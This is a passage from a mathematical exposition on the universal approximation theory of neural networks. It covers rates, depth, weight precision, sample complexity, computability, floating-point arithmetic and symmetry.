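Suppose there are three inputs x, y and z, and each hidden unit is connected to only two of them. The weight vectors can now have infinitely many directions, but the network still has the form g(x,y) + h(y,z) + k(x,z). Applying ∂x∂y∂z to this form gives 0, because each term lacks one of the variables, while applying it to xyz gives 1. The four-corner sum becomes a sum over the eight corners of the unit cube, with a plus sign where the number of ones is odd and a minus sign where it is even. This sum is 0 for the network and 1 for xyz, so the error is at least 1/8 at some corner. The bound is again exact, because xyz − (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2)(z − 1/2) has the form g + h + k and differs from xyz by at most 1/8 on the cube.

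Lin and Pinkus (1993), in *Fundamentality of ridge functions*, settled the general case of sums of functions g(Ax), where A is a d-row matrix from a given set and g is any continuous function of d variables. When d = 1, each g(Ax) is an ordinary ridge function. In the example with three inputs, each matrix selects two of the inputs.

Only the row space of A, the set of all combinations of its rows, affects which functions can be approximated. On a compact set, sums of ridge functions g_i(c_i·u) approximate g(u). Substituting u = Ax turns each c_i·u into a dot product of x with a combination of the rows of A. Sums of the functions g(Ax) can therefore approximate the same functions as sums of ridge functions with directions in the row spaces. These sums are dense if and only if no nonzero polynomial vanishes on all the row spaces. In the example, the row spaces are the three coordinate planes,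 and the polynomial abc vanishes on all of them, so the sums are not dense.

When density fails, these polynomials also determine which functions can still be approximated. Lin and Pinkus describe the closure as the set of functions that can be approximated by polynomials q with p(D)q = 0 for every p that vanishes on the row spaces. A finite list of such p is always enough. A continuous function f is therefore a limit of sums of functions g(Ax) exactly when it satisfies all the equations p(D)f = 0 in the integrated sense. A symmetry that ties a network's weights together can lead to equations of the same kind.

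### Small weights

Limiting the size of the weights harms approximation much less than limiting their direction. Kůrková (1994) recounts the two main results in *Approximation of Functions by Perceptron Networks with Bounded Number of Hidden Units*. Stinchcombe and White proved in 1990 that networks can remain universal when no weight or threshold exceeds a constant that depends on σ. Hornik showed in 1993 that this bound can be arbitrarily small.

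For smooth σ, the weights can be restricted to values close to 0 because the proof of the theorem uses only such weights. *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* gives a more general version, in which the weight vectors can be arbitrarily small and the thresholds can come from any open interval on which σ is Riemann integrable and not almost everywhere equal to a polynomial.

Without the condition on the interval, universal approximation can fail. If a ReLU network has thresholds between 1 and 2 and weights so small that |w·x| is always below 1, every unit stays on the straight part of the ReLU and the network is affine. Thresholds between −0.01 and 0.01 are enough for universal approximation, because that interval contains the ReLU's corner. For example, ReLU(5x − 3) can be rewritten with a threshold in that interval as 1,000 · ReLU(0.005x − 0.003).

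As this example shows, a network with small weights inside its hidden units may need large output weights. If the output weights must also be small, the network can use many copies of each unit instead. The softplus network for x² with h = 0.1 has two units with output weight 400 and subtracts 800 ln 2. With output weights of 1 and −1, it needs 400 copies of each unit and 800 constant units equal to ln 2, or 1,600 units in total. Kůrková noted in 1994 that little was known about the trade-off between the bound on the weights and the smallest possible number of units.

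A bound on both the weights and the number of units rules out universality, but it guarantees that a best approximation exists. Kůrková proved this for bounded continuous σ by showing that the networks form a compact set of functions. Without a bound on the weights, there may be no best network. Take two sigmoid units with output weights n and −n:

n[σ(x + 1/n) − σ(x)].

As n grows, this tends to the derivative of the sigmoid, 1/(2 + 2 cosh x), an example that Kůrková credits to Girosi and Poggio. Two units can approximate this function as closely as one likes, but no finite number of units equals it exactly. If the weights have a fixed bound, the error with two units can't fall below some positive value.

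## How many neurons does a given accuracy require?

Pinkus's theorem guarantees that some finite width is enough for each target and accuracy, but it gives no bound on that width. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2018) shows that, with two or more inputs and any continuous σ, no formula can cover all continuous functions. For any sequence of errors tending to zero, there is a continuous function for which the best shallow network has a larger error at every width. Useful bounds therefore apply to a restricted class of targets.

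### Smooth targets

The usual class contains the functions on the unit ball in n dimensions whose values and partial derivatives up to order m all lie between −1 and 1. Hrushikesh Mhaskar proved in 1996 that shallow networks with r hidden units can approximate every function in this class with an error of at most

C r^(−m/n),

where C depends on n and m but not on the target or on r. According to Hutter, this holds for every σ that is smooth but not a polynomial on some interval, such as the sigmoid.

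The proof works by counting the units needed to build polynomials. Polynomials of degree k approximate every function in the class with an error of order k^(−m). Every such polynomial is a sum of one-variable polynomials along about k^(n−1) fixed directions, and each one-variable polynomial takes k + 1 units. The number of units r is therefore about k^n, so k is about r^(1/n) and the error is about r^(−m/n). For example, with two inputs and k = 10, 11 directions with 11 units each can approximate every polynomial of degree 10 as closely as one likes.

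Constants aside, an error of ε takes ε^(−n/m) units. The table gives this number for ten inputs.

| Bounded derivatives | Units for error 0.1 | Units for error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 10^10 | 10^20 |
| m = 2 | 100,000 | 10^10 |
| m = 5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| m = 10 | 10 | 100 |

For a fixed m, the number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is known as the "curse of dimensionality". Smoothness offsets this growth, but having five derivatives bounded by 1 is a strong condition. The fifth derivative of sin(10x_1) reaches 100,000, so the function must be divided by 100,000 to belong to the class for m = 5. An error of 0.1 in the original function is then an error of 10^(−6) in the scaled one, for which the formula gives 10^12 units. About 65 step units are enough, however, because this function varies in only one direction. The formula gives the number needed for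 the worst function in the class, and a particular target can need far fewer.

The hidden units in Mhaskar's bound can be the same for all targets, with only the output weights changing. Li, Mao and Xu (2026) point out in *Sharp Sobolev Approximation on General Domains by Linearized Shallow Networks* that an earlier explicit construction of this kind may need weights that are extremely close together. With one input and 21 units, its guarantee requires a spacing between weights of roughly 10^(−10) or less. For tanh, they obtain the same rate in mean squared error with evenly spread directions and thresholds spread over a fixed interval.

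### Can a better choice of parameters beat this rate?

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that no method can beat this rate if its parameters depend continuously on the target. Suppose a method describes each target by d numbers and builds the approximation from them. We can divide the domain into d + 1 cells, each about d^(−1/n) wide, and put a smooth bump in each. A bump of width δ can be about δ^m high without violating the derivative bounds, so these bumps can have heights of order d^(−m/n).

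We multiply each bump by a number between −1 and 1, with at least one number equal to 1 or −1, and add the results. The possible lists of d + 1 multipliers form the surface of a cube, which is a deformed d-dimensional sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from this sphere to lists of d numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So there is a sum f for which the method gives f and −f the same parameters, and therefore the same approximation. At the top of one of the bumps, f and −f differ by twice the bump's height, so the error for one of them is at least that height.

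A shallow network has (n + 2)r parameters, so under this condition its worst-case error is at least of order r^(−m/n), which matches Mhaskar's upper bound. The argument also applies to deep networks, polynomials and any other method with continuously chosen parameters.

The known lower bound for general σ is weaker if the parameters may jump when the target changes slightly. Vitaly Maiorov proved that for two or more inputs and any σ, the worst root mean squared error is at least of order r^(−m/(n−1)). The exponent contains n − 1 because the proof allows each hidden unit to be any ridge function, so only the number of directions matters, and about k^(n−1) directions are enough for polynomials of degree k. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 10^9 units if m = 1 and 63 if m = 5, so even an ideal σ would reduce the number of units only a little.

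The logistic sigmoid saves even fewer neurons. In *On the near optimality of the stochastic approximation of smooth functions*, Maiorov and Meir prove a lower bound on its error of order (r ln r)^(−m/n), without assuming that the weights depend continuously on the target function. This bound differs from Mhaskar's rate only by a logarithmic factor.

### Barron's bound

Andrew Barron obtained a rate without n in the exponent by choosing a different class of targets. Suppose f is a superposition of waves e^(iw·x) with amplitudes a(w), and that the Fourier norm

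C_f = ∫ |w| |a(w)| dw

is finite. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that on a ball of radius R around 0, some network with r sigmoidal units and an added constant has a mean squared error of at most (2RC_f)²/r. The root mean squared error is therefore at most 2RC_f r^(−1/2).

The proof expresses f, up to a constant, as an average of hidden units. On the ball, w·x varies by at most 2R|w|, so the total rise and fall of a wave of amplitude 1 is at most 2R|w|. A staircase of step units can follow the wave with output weights whose absolute values add up to at most this total. Combining all the waves gives f − f(0) as a mixture of step units with total weight at most 2RC_f, so f − f(0) is the average of units ±2RC_f H(w·x + b) over some probability distribution.

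If we draw r units at random from this distribution and average them, the variance of the result at each input is at most (2RC_f)²/r. The expected mean squared error is no larger, so at least one draw achieves the bound. Steep sigmoids can then replace the steps. The dimension is absent from the rate for the same reason that an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people are asked and hardly at all on the size of the population.

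The dimension can still enter through C_f. For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2), C_f is slightly less than √n. On the unit ball, the bound for an error of 0.1 is about 3,800 units with ten inputs and 40,000 with a hundred, which is modest growth. But consider

f(x) = 2^(n/2) sin x_1 sin x_2 ⋯ sin x_n

on the cube where each input runs from −π to π. Its mean square is 1 for every n. It consists of 2^n waves with amplitudes of size 2^(−n/2) and frequency vectors of length √n, so C_f = √n · 2^(n/2). For an error of 0.1, the bound is about 63,000 units with two inputs but 1.7 × 10^12 with twenty.

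The rate r^(−1/2) also depends on choosing the hidden units to suit the target. Barron showed that if any r functions are fixed in advance and only their coefficients can change, the worst mean squared error in the class is at least of order r^(−2/n). For ten inputs and a root mean squared error of 0.1, this bound requires about 10^10 functions, ignoring constants. Kůrková and Sanguineti extend the comparison to networks with other kinds of units in *Dimension-independent approximation by neural networks and its comparison with linear approximation*.

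Yuly Makovoz improved Barron's rate to r^(−1/2 − 1/(2n)) in 1996, and Mukherjee and Talukdar note that he also proved a matching lower bound. The improvement comes from sorting the units into about r groups of similar ones and drawing one unit from each group. A step unit depends on n numbers, n − 1 for its direction and one for its position, so the jumps of two units in the same group are about r^(−1/n) apart. The two units differ only on the slab between their jumps, so their root mean squared difference is about r^(−1/(2n)), and Barron's rate of r^(−1/2) is multiplied by this factor. The exponent is −1 with one input, as for the staircase, but with ten inputs it is −0.55, only slightly better than Barron's −0.5.

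### Activation functions that store every polynomial

Networks with some specially built activation functions need far fewer units. With the σ described earlier, which stores each polynomial with rational coefficients on its own interval, one unit is enough for any target with one input. Such a σ can be smooth, sigmoidal and almost increasing, and *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron* (2016) gives an algorithm for constructing one.

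With several inputs, Maiorov's lower bound rules out any fixed width for one hidden layer, but Maiorov and Pinkus (1999), in *Lower bounds for approximation by MLP neural networks*, proved that two hidden layers of fixed size are enough. Their proof uses Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which states that every continuous function on the cube [0,1]^n has the exact form

f(x) = Σ_i g(λ_1 χ_i(x_1) + … + λ_n χ_i(x_n)), where i runs from 1 to 2n + 1.

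The constants λ_j and the increasing functions χ_i are the same for every target f, and only the continuous one-variable function g depends on f. Because σ contains close approximations to all continuous functions of one variable, the first hidden layer can approximate the χ_i and the second can approximate g. Since g is uniformly continuous, small errors in the first layer cause only small errors in the output.

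Maiorov and Pinkus's σ is also sigmoidal, strictly increasing and analytic. Because it is increasing, it cannot contain a decreasing function, but it can contain that function plus a steep line. Two extra units then subtract the line, so each one-variable function takes three units. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (Yarotsky, 2021) states the theorem for n inputs with 6n + 3 units in the second layer, each with 3n first-layer units of its own. With ten inputs, that is 63 units in the second layer and 1,890 in the first, for every continuous target and every accuracy. Hutter shares the units that subtract the lines, which reduces the counts to 4n + 3 in the second layer and (4n + 3)(2n + 1) in the first, or 43 and 903 for ten inputs.

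Yarotsky calls a set of activation functions "superexpressive" if a network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function by adjusting its weights alone. He showed that some simple sets have this property, such as the sine and arcsine together. Rounding down provides the easiest illustration. If we divide the cube into N small, numbered cells, the network can compute the number k of the cell that contains the input. It then turns k into a value a_k, where a_1, …, a_N are rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are. Finally, it multiplies a_k by a weight s and keeps only the fractional part. As s varies, the fractional parts of sa_1, …, sa_N come arbitrarily close to every list of N numbers between 0 and 1, so one weight can encode the target's values in all the cells.

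For two cells with a_1 = 1 and a_2 = √2, suppose the target values are 0.5 and 0.2. The weight s = 6.5 gives 0.5 and 0.192, and s = 105.5 gives 0.5 and 0.1995. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, reduce the idea to a formula with three adjustable numbers,

θ_1 cos(θ_2 cos⌊θ_3 x⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. These functions can approximate every continuous function on [0,1].

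The ReLU, the sigmoid and most other activation functions in use are not superexpressive. Yarotsky's proof shows that the output of a fixed-size network with such a σ can cross a given level only a limited number of times along a line, whatever its weights. If a target oscillates between −1 and 1 more often than that, the error is at least 1. Periodic activation functions avoid this limit because a larger weight produces more oscillations.

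Gradient training improves a network by many small changes to its weights, so it could not use superexpressive networks. In the example with two cells, getting from s = 6.5 to the better value 105.5 means passing through s = 7, where the outputs are 0 and 0.90. Similarly, if σ stores polynomials, a slightly better polynomial may lie on a distant interval, with bad approximations in between. Hutter concludes that in a reasonable method, small changes in the approximation should require only small changes in the weights. These constructions don't meet that condition, so they don't contradict the lower bound of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli.

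### What depth saves

With ordinary activation functions, depth can save a great many units. Matus Telgarsky's 2016 example uses the tent map T, which rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1/2] and falls back to 0 on [1/2, 1]. Two ReLU units compute it:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) for x in [0,1].

Applying T again folds the interval a second time, so T(T(x)) has two peaks. After k applications, the resulting function has 2^(k−1) peaks and 2^k straight pieces. A network with k hidden layers of two units each computes this function exactly.

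A shallow ReLU network with one input and r units has at most r + 1 straight pieces. The repeated tent map alternates between 0 and 1 at the points j/2^k, so any function that stays within less than 1/2 of it must cross the level 1/2 at least 2^k times. A straight piece can cross that level only once, so a shallow network with error below 1/2 needs at least 2^k − 1 units. For k = 10, the deep network has 20 units, while a shallow one with fewer than 1,023 has an error of at least 1/2, so it does no better than the constant function 1/2.

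Even moderately deep networks can need many more units than deeper ones. Each layer of N units multiplies the number of pieces by at most N + 1, so L layers produce at most (N + 1)^L pieces. For k = 100, the deep network has 200 units, but a network with ten hidden layers of equal width needs at least 1,023 units per layer to get the error below 1/2.

Repeated tents also help with less contrived targets. On [0,1],

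x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − …,

and stopping after k tents leaves an error of at most 4^(−k−1). Ten layers of three units, two for the tent and one for the running total, therefore give x² to within 2.4 × 10^(−7). A shallow ReLU network needs more than 700 units for this, because a straight line over an interval of length ℓ misses x² by at least ℓ²/8. Since products can be built from squares, deep ReLU networks can approximate polynomials efficiently too.

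With many inputs, a second hidden layer can greatly reduce the width a network needs. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite a 2016 result by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, who found functions that two hidden layers can represent with a width polynomial in the number of inputs, n. A network with one hidden layer cannot approximate these functions unless its width is exponential in n.

For targets with m derivatives, ReLU networks of fixed width 25n + 31 and growing depth reach an error of order P^(−2m/n), where P is the number of parameters. This exponent is twice Mhaskar's. With ten inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, it reduces the number of parameters needed from 10^10 to 100,000, ignoring constants. The bound of DeVore, Howard and Micchelli implies that the parameters of these networks cannot depend continuously on the target.

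### Trading neurons for digits

If a few weights can replace billions of neurons, the information about the target function must be in the digits of those weights. Several papers from 2026 measure how many digits the weights need.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, use a single activation function that equals 2^t − 1 for negative t and a triangular wave for positive t. They approximate functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1, and they measure average error. A network with n inputs, six hidden layers and at most 8n + 27 nonzero parameters can reach any error ε, but the logarithm of its largest parameter must grow like ε^(−n). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the network has at most 107 nonzero parameters, but the largest has on the order of 10^10 digits, ignoring constant factors.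 The largest number in standard 64-bit arithmetic has 309 digits. They proved that no fixed Lipschitz activation function can improve on this growth rate when the network's size is fixed.

They also found how width and precision trade off at fixed depth. If each layer has at most N units and each parameter has B binary digits, the best possible worst-case error is of order

(N²B)^(−1/n).

A layer of N units has about N² weights, so N²B is roughly the total number of bits in the network. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, N²B must be about 10^10. Layers of 50,000 units with 4 bits per parameter would be enough, as would layers of 1,000 units with 10,000 bits per parameter. At the theorem's minimum width, 2n + 3 = 23, each parameter needs about 19 million bits. In ReLU networks of fixed depth, extra bits can't replace units indefinitely, because the worst-case error stays at least of order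 (N² log N)^(−1/n) for large N, however large or precise the parameters are.

A network whose size does not depend on the required accuracy can still be very large. In *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2026) constructed fixed-size networks that approximate both a function with bounded second derivatives and its first derivatives. For n inputs, their width is at most 4^n(5n² + 8n + 3), which is 624 for two inputs and about 600 million for ten. An earlier construction with the same activation function approximates only the function's values and needs a width of 36n(2n + 1), or 7,560 for ten inputs. The width of the new networks grows exponentially with n because the proof does not use Kolmogorov's theorem to reduce the problem to one variable.

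A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of bits needed to specify a network, regardless of its activation function, its depth or how its parameters are chosen. Divide the domain into cells and put a bump of height ε in each, pointing either up or down. For targets with m bounded derivatives, there is room for about ε^(−n/m) bumps, and each choice of directions gives a different target. Two of these targets differ by 2ε wherever their bumps point in opposite directions, so no network can approximate both with error less than ε. Since b bits can specify at most 2^b networks, b must be at least the number of bumps. For ten inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes.

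Mao and Xu compare methods by this measure. Classical polynomial approximation comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The very deep ReLU networks lose their advantage, because small changes in their parameters can have exponentially large effects on the output. Under the available stability bound, each of the P parameters needs about P² bits, for a total of about P³. With b bits in total, the error is then b^(−2m/(3n)), worse than the b^(−m/n) that polynomials nearly achieve. Mao and Xu note that a better construction might improve the network's exponent, but the counting argument shows that it cannot exceed m/n.

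Barron's bound is different because its class of targets needs fewer bits. For the corresponding class of averages of ReLU units, Mao and Xu show that the number of bits grows at the same rate as for functions with (n + 3)/2 derivatives, where fractional derivatives are allowed. This is 6.5 derivatives for ten inputs and 51.5 for a hundred. The targets therefore become more restricted as the dimension grows, which is partly why the rate does not deteriorate. Polynomials achieve the same rate for functions with that many derivatives, and Mao and Xu conclude that the apparent advantages of networks come largely from comparing classes of different complexity.

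That conclusion is persuasive for fixed-size and very deep networks, which use more digits in their weights instead of more neurons. It is less persuasive for Barron's result, because two classes can need the same number of bits and still contain different functions. On Barron's class, any method that combines r functions fixed in advance has a mean squared error of at least order r^(−2/n), while a network with r hidden units adapted to the target achieves order 1/r.

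## What does the theorem leave unsaid about a trained network?

A trained network is useful only if good weights exist, training finds them, and the network is right on inputs outside the training data. Pinkus's theorem shows only that good weights exist. It also assumes that inputs come from a compact set and that arithmetic is exact, but real inputs can fall outside the expected range and computers round their results.

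### Finding the weights

Finding good weights for a network of fixed size can be hard even when it has very few units. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden step units and one output step unit has weights that correctly classify a given list of labelled examples. No algorithm can therefore solve this problem in polynomial time for every list unless P = NP. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, this is a worst-case result and does not make every practical training problem hard.

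Extra units remove this difficulty. With one hidden unit per example and suitable hidden weights, solving a system of linear equations gives output weights that fit all the labels.

### How many samples pin down the target?

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, asked how many values of a function are needed to approximate it, given only that networks can approximate it well. Their class consists of the functions on [0,1]^n that can be approximated, for every W, with an error of at most W^(−α) by some ReLU network with at most W nonzero weights. When α is large, small networks are very accurate. A method can use any rule to turn the function's values at N points into an approximation, so gradient descent on a training set is included.

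The obstacle is a narrow spike. Consider networks with two hidden layers and weights between −1 and 1. Such a network has at most W paths from any one input to the output, so its slope is at most of order W. A spike of height W^(−α) can therefore be as narrow as W^(−(1+α)). It belongs to the class, because networks with W weights can compute it exactly and for smaller networks the zero function is close enough. But N sample points leave a gap of width about N^(−1/n) somewhere. If the spike fits into the gap, every sample is 0, whether the spike points up or down. The method gives the same answer in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least the height of the spike, which works out as

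N^(−α/(n(1+α))), up to a constant.

Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that this rate is exact and that choosing the sample points at random doesn't improve it. For ten inputs and α = 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 10^20 samples, ignoring constants, although by assumption a network with ten nonzero weights can achieve that error. Even as α grows without limit, the number of samples only falls towards 10^10. Larger weights or more layers allow steeper spikes and make the rate worse. Their theorem doesn't cover networks with one hidden layer.

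Polynomials have no such gap. If they approximate a function at a certain rate, a method can achieve the same rate using about as many samples of the function as the polynomial has coefficients.

A narrow spike matters less for the average error. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, proved that the L^p error cannot fall faster than about N^(−(1/p + 1/n)) on such a class, however large α is. For ten inputs and p = 2, the exponent is 0.6, where the earlier bound allowed 1.5. This raises the minimum number of samples for an error of 0.01 from about 22 to about 2,200, again ignoring constants. They also extended the result to neural operators, which are networks that map functions to functions. For these, the exponent is at most 1/p, and no negative power of N bounds the largest deviation.

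Even if the target function is itself a ReLU network whose architecture is known, the number of samples needed to keep the largest error small grows exponentially with both the network's depth and its number of inputs, as Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022).

All these bounds are for the worst function in a class. Networks learn useful functions of thousands of inputs from far fewer samples than the bounds on maximum error require. So either those functions have more structure than the class guarantees, or a small average error is enough in practice.

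### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Unlimited samples do not always help either. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) studied how to recover a signal x from linear measurements y = Ax when there are fewer measurements than unknowns, as in some medical scans. A standard method chooses, among the signals that fit the measurements, one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For each matrix A and each finite list of measurements, some network gives such a solution for every item on the list. The training algorithm can obtain A and the measurements to any number of digits, but never exactly.

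In *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook states that for any whole number K ≥ 3, there is a class of problems for which no algorithm always produces a network with K correct digits, and no randomised algorithm does so with probability above 1/2. An algorithm can achieve K − 1 digits, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount of training data. For K − 2 digits, a single training sample can be enough. These limits hold for any architecture, and the problems are well-conditioned by the usual measures.

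A problem with two unknowns and one measurement, x_1 + ax_2 = 1 with a close to 1, shows how this can happen. If a is slightly above 1, the solution with the smallest |x_1| + |x_2| is (0, 1/a), and if a is slightly below 1, it is (1, 0). An algorithm that reads a = 1.000… must stop after finitely many digits, which also fit values just above and just below 1. The two solutions are about 1.41 apart, so its answer is at least about 0.7 away from one of them. If the measurement is 0.001 instead of 1, both solutions shrink by a factor of 1,000 and the error appears three decimal places later.

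In this example, the solution jumps as A changes, so no algorithm could compute it, with or without a network. For a fixed A, this problem cannot be detected from the existence of a good network.

Colbrook and colleagues also report an experiment with a 19 × 20 matrix and 8,000 samples. Where the theorem rules out an error of 0.001, a trained network had an error of 0.003, and raising the precision of the inputs from 10 to 30 binary digits did not reduce it. This limit no longer applies if A meets an extra condition, which ensures that a nearly optimal solution is close to the true signal. They then give an algorithm that computes networks whose error falls exponentially with the number of hidden layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how well the signal fits the model.

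*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) shows that no algorithm can compute the loss-minimising weights of a certain shallow network, though an algorithm might find a network with nearly the same outputs as the optimal one. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that, for many simple classification problems, training a ReLU network of fixed architecture produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist.

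Even when all of a network's weights are known, its integral can be hard to compute. In *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025) turn a logical formula into a ReLU network with three hidden layers. The network is zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. If some assignment does, the network's integral is above a known positive number, so a sufficiently accurate estimate of the integral would show whether the formula can be satisfied. They conclude that no algorithm can integrate all such networks at a better rate than random sampling, whose error is inversely proportional to the square root of the running time. This assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly that brute force is nearly the best way to test such formulas. Fast methods do exist for integrating networks with one hidden layer.

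### Inputs outside the compact set

A ReLU network cannot approximate x² over the whole real line, because its graph is straight beyond its last bend. It cannot approximate the sine there either, although the sine is bounded. A sloping line's error grows without bound, and a horizontal line's error reaches at least 1 because the sine keeps returning to 1 and −1. So no ReLU network has a smaller worst-case error for the sine than the constant 0 does.

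Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, determined which functions networks can approximate on the whole space, with error still measured by the largest deviation. If σ is continuous, is not a polynomial, and approaches a polynomial at each end (the two polynomials may differ), then one hidden layer is enough to approximate every continuous function that tends to 0 at infinity. The ReLU, GELU, softplus and all continuous sigmoidal functions meet these conditions.

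The exact condition on σ is that networks with one input can approximate, on the whole line, at least one nonzero continuous function that tends to 0 at both ends. For the ReLU, one such function is the tent σ(t + 1) − 2σ(t) + σ(t − 1), which is 0 outside [−1,1]. The sine and e^t are universal on compact sets but do not meet this condition, because sums of sines keep returning close to their earlier values and a sum of exponentials is unbounded unless it is constant.

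The theorem is surprising for two inputs, because a hidden unit is constant along parallel lines and so no nonzero shallow network tends to 0 in every direction. Van Nuland's proof averages ridges. A network can sum the tent g(a·x) over N evenly spaced directions a, with an output weight of 1/N on each. The sum is 1 at the origin. Far away, the ridges have spread apart, so at most one covers any point and the sum is at most 1/N. As N grows, the sums converge uniformly to a round hill that tends to 0 in every direction. With N = 100, the network still has ridges of height 0.01 that extend to infinity.

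With sigmoid units, networks with two hidden layers can approximate more functions on the whole plane than networks with one, although not on compact sets. Let s be the logistic sigmoid and let the target be s(x)s(y), a smooth version of "x and y are both positive". Far out in a direction u, a sigmoid unit tends to 0 or 1, and in the direction −u it tends to the other value. So for any network with one hidden layer, the limit in direction u plus the limit in direction −u is the same for all u, except for finitely many directions along which some unit doesn't change. For the target, this sum is 1 near u = (1,1) and 0 near u = (1,−1). These sums differ by 1 and involve four limits in total, so the network's error is at least 1/4. Two hidden layers can approximate this target, and van Nuland proved that further layers add nothing. If σ has the same finite limit at both ends, like e^(−t²), one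 hidden layer can already approximate everything that deeper networks can.

### Rounded arithmetic

In the 16-bit format float16, numbers have 11 significant binary digits. The largest is 65,504 and the smallest positive one is 2^(−24). A bounded set contains only finitely many such numbers, so a network could in principle be exactly right on all of them. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) still defines universality by approximation, allowing an error of ε on top of the unavoidable rounding of the target. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues proved that for most common activation functions, some network gives the correctly rounded value of the target, which need not be continuous, at every floating-point input in [−1,1]^n.

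Their theorem also covers the identity activation, σ(t) = t. A network with this activation is always affine in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it nonlinear. For example, suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a float16 network computes 0.45x + 0.45y, adds 1,024 in one layer and subtracts it in the next. Float16 contains only whole numbers between 1,024 and 2,048, so the result is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This equals xy for all four input pairs, which no affine function can do.

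In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replace the condition that σ is not a polynomial with distinguishability, which requires that for any two different inputs, some unit in the first hidden layer gives different values. This condition is necessary because later layers cannot separate inputs for which every first-layer unit gives the same values. They prove that it is also sufficient under mild conditions on the values and range of σ, and that three hidden layers are enough. The result holds for any order of summation and for many activation functions computed with small errors.

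The table compares the two conditions. "No" in the last column means that some functions are impossible if the inputs can be as large as 8,192 in float16, or correspondingly larger in more precise formats.

| Activation function | Universal in exact arithmetic? | Every function in floating point? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, sin t | yes | yes |
| t | no | yes |
| cos t, cosh t, e^(−t²/2) | yes | no |
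| 1 + t² | no | no |

The cosine fails because it cannot separate 0 from 2^(−24). If inputs can reach 8,192, a weight of 8 or more makes some weighted inputs overflow, and the cosine of infinity is undefined. With a smaller weight w and a threshold b, the two inputs become b and b + w·2^(−24), which round to the same number unless |b| is below about 0.002. But that close to 0, the cosine always rounds to 1. The sine can separate them because sin t is close to t near 0, where floating-point numbers are very dense. If inputs are limited to [−1,1], the cosine can also separate the two, with a weight of 60,000 and a threshold of 1.

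Proving that a network can match a function exactly at every input is stronger than proving that it can approximate the function, but it tells us no more about learning. Two float16 inputs in [−1,1] have about 940 million possible pairs of values, and the theorem amounts to a lookup table for all of them. Hwang and colleagues also proved that if a robust classifier exists, some network makes the same predictions, and a simple interval calculation can prove that the network is robust. Yet they report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best provably robust networks are less than 63% accurate, while ordinary networks exceed 99%.

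### What a failure of density rules out

There is still a good argument that universality matters for trained networks. If a target is at least a distance δ from every network of a given kind, no data, training method or width can bring the largest error below δ. For example, if each hidden unit receives only one of two inputs, the largest error in approximating xy on the unit square is at least 1/4.

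How much this matters depends on the task. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the best sum g(x) + h(y) has a root mean squared error of only 1/12 and accounts for six sevenths of the variance of xy. A failure of density also shows only that the networks cannot approximate at least one target function arbitrarily well, and nobody may need that function. Some networks without thresholds, for example, still classify standard images well.

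The failure also need not show up in training. If no two training examples have the same value of x, a function of x alone can fit all the labels exactly, so the training error can be zero. The bound of 1/4 applies to the whole square, so the error then appears on new inputs.

Rounding is a more serious objection, because the bound assumes exact arithmetic. Even when each hidden unit receives only one input, the trick with 1,024 lets the network compute xy exactly at the four corners, if the output layer adds the terms in the right order. But the weights must be chosen to make the rounding error large. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.01, the network's largest error in approximating xy is still at least 0.24.

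## What can a network that respects a symmetry approximate at best?

Many target functions have a known symmetry. For example, the largest of n numbers does not depend on their order. An ordinary MLP that approximates this function usually gives slightly different outputs for different orders. If we build the symmetry into the weights, the output is exactly the same for every order. But such a network cannot approximate a function that depends on the order, so it is not universal in the usual sense. At best it can approximate every continuous function that has the symmetry, and whether it does depends on its hidden layer.

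### Groups and orbits

A group is a set of transformations that contains the identity (which changes nothing), the inverse of each transformation, and the composition of any two. The n! ways of reordering a list of n numbers form the symmetric group, S_n. The n cyclic shifts of the list form a smaller group. A group G acts on the inputs if each g in G turns every input x into an input gx, and the composition gh turns x into g(hx).

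The orbit of x is the set of all inputs gx. Under S_3, the orbit of (1,2,3) has six members, the orbit of (1,1,2) has three, and the orbit of (1,1,1) has one. Each orbit corresponds to one unordered collection of numbers, with repeats allowed.

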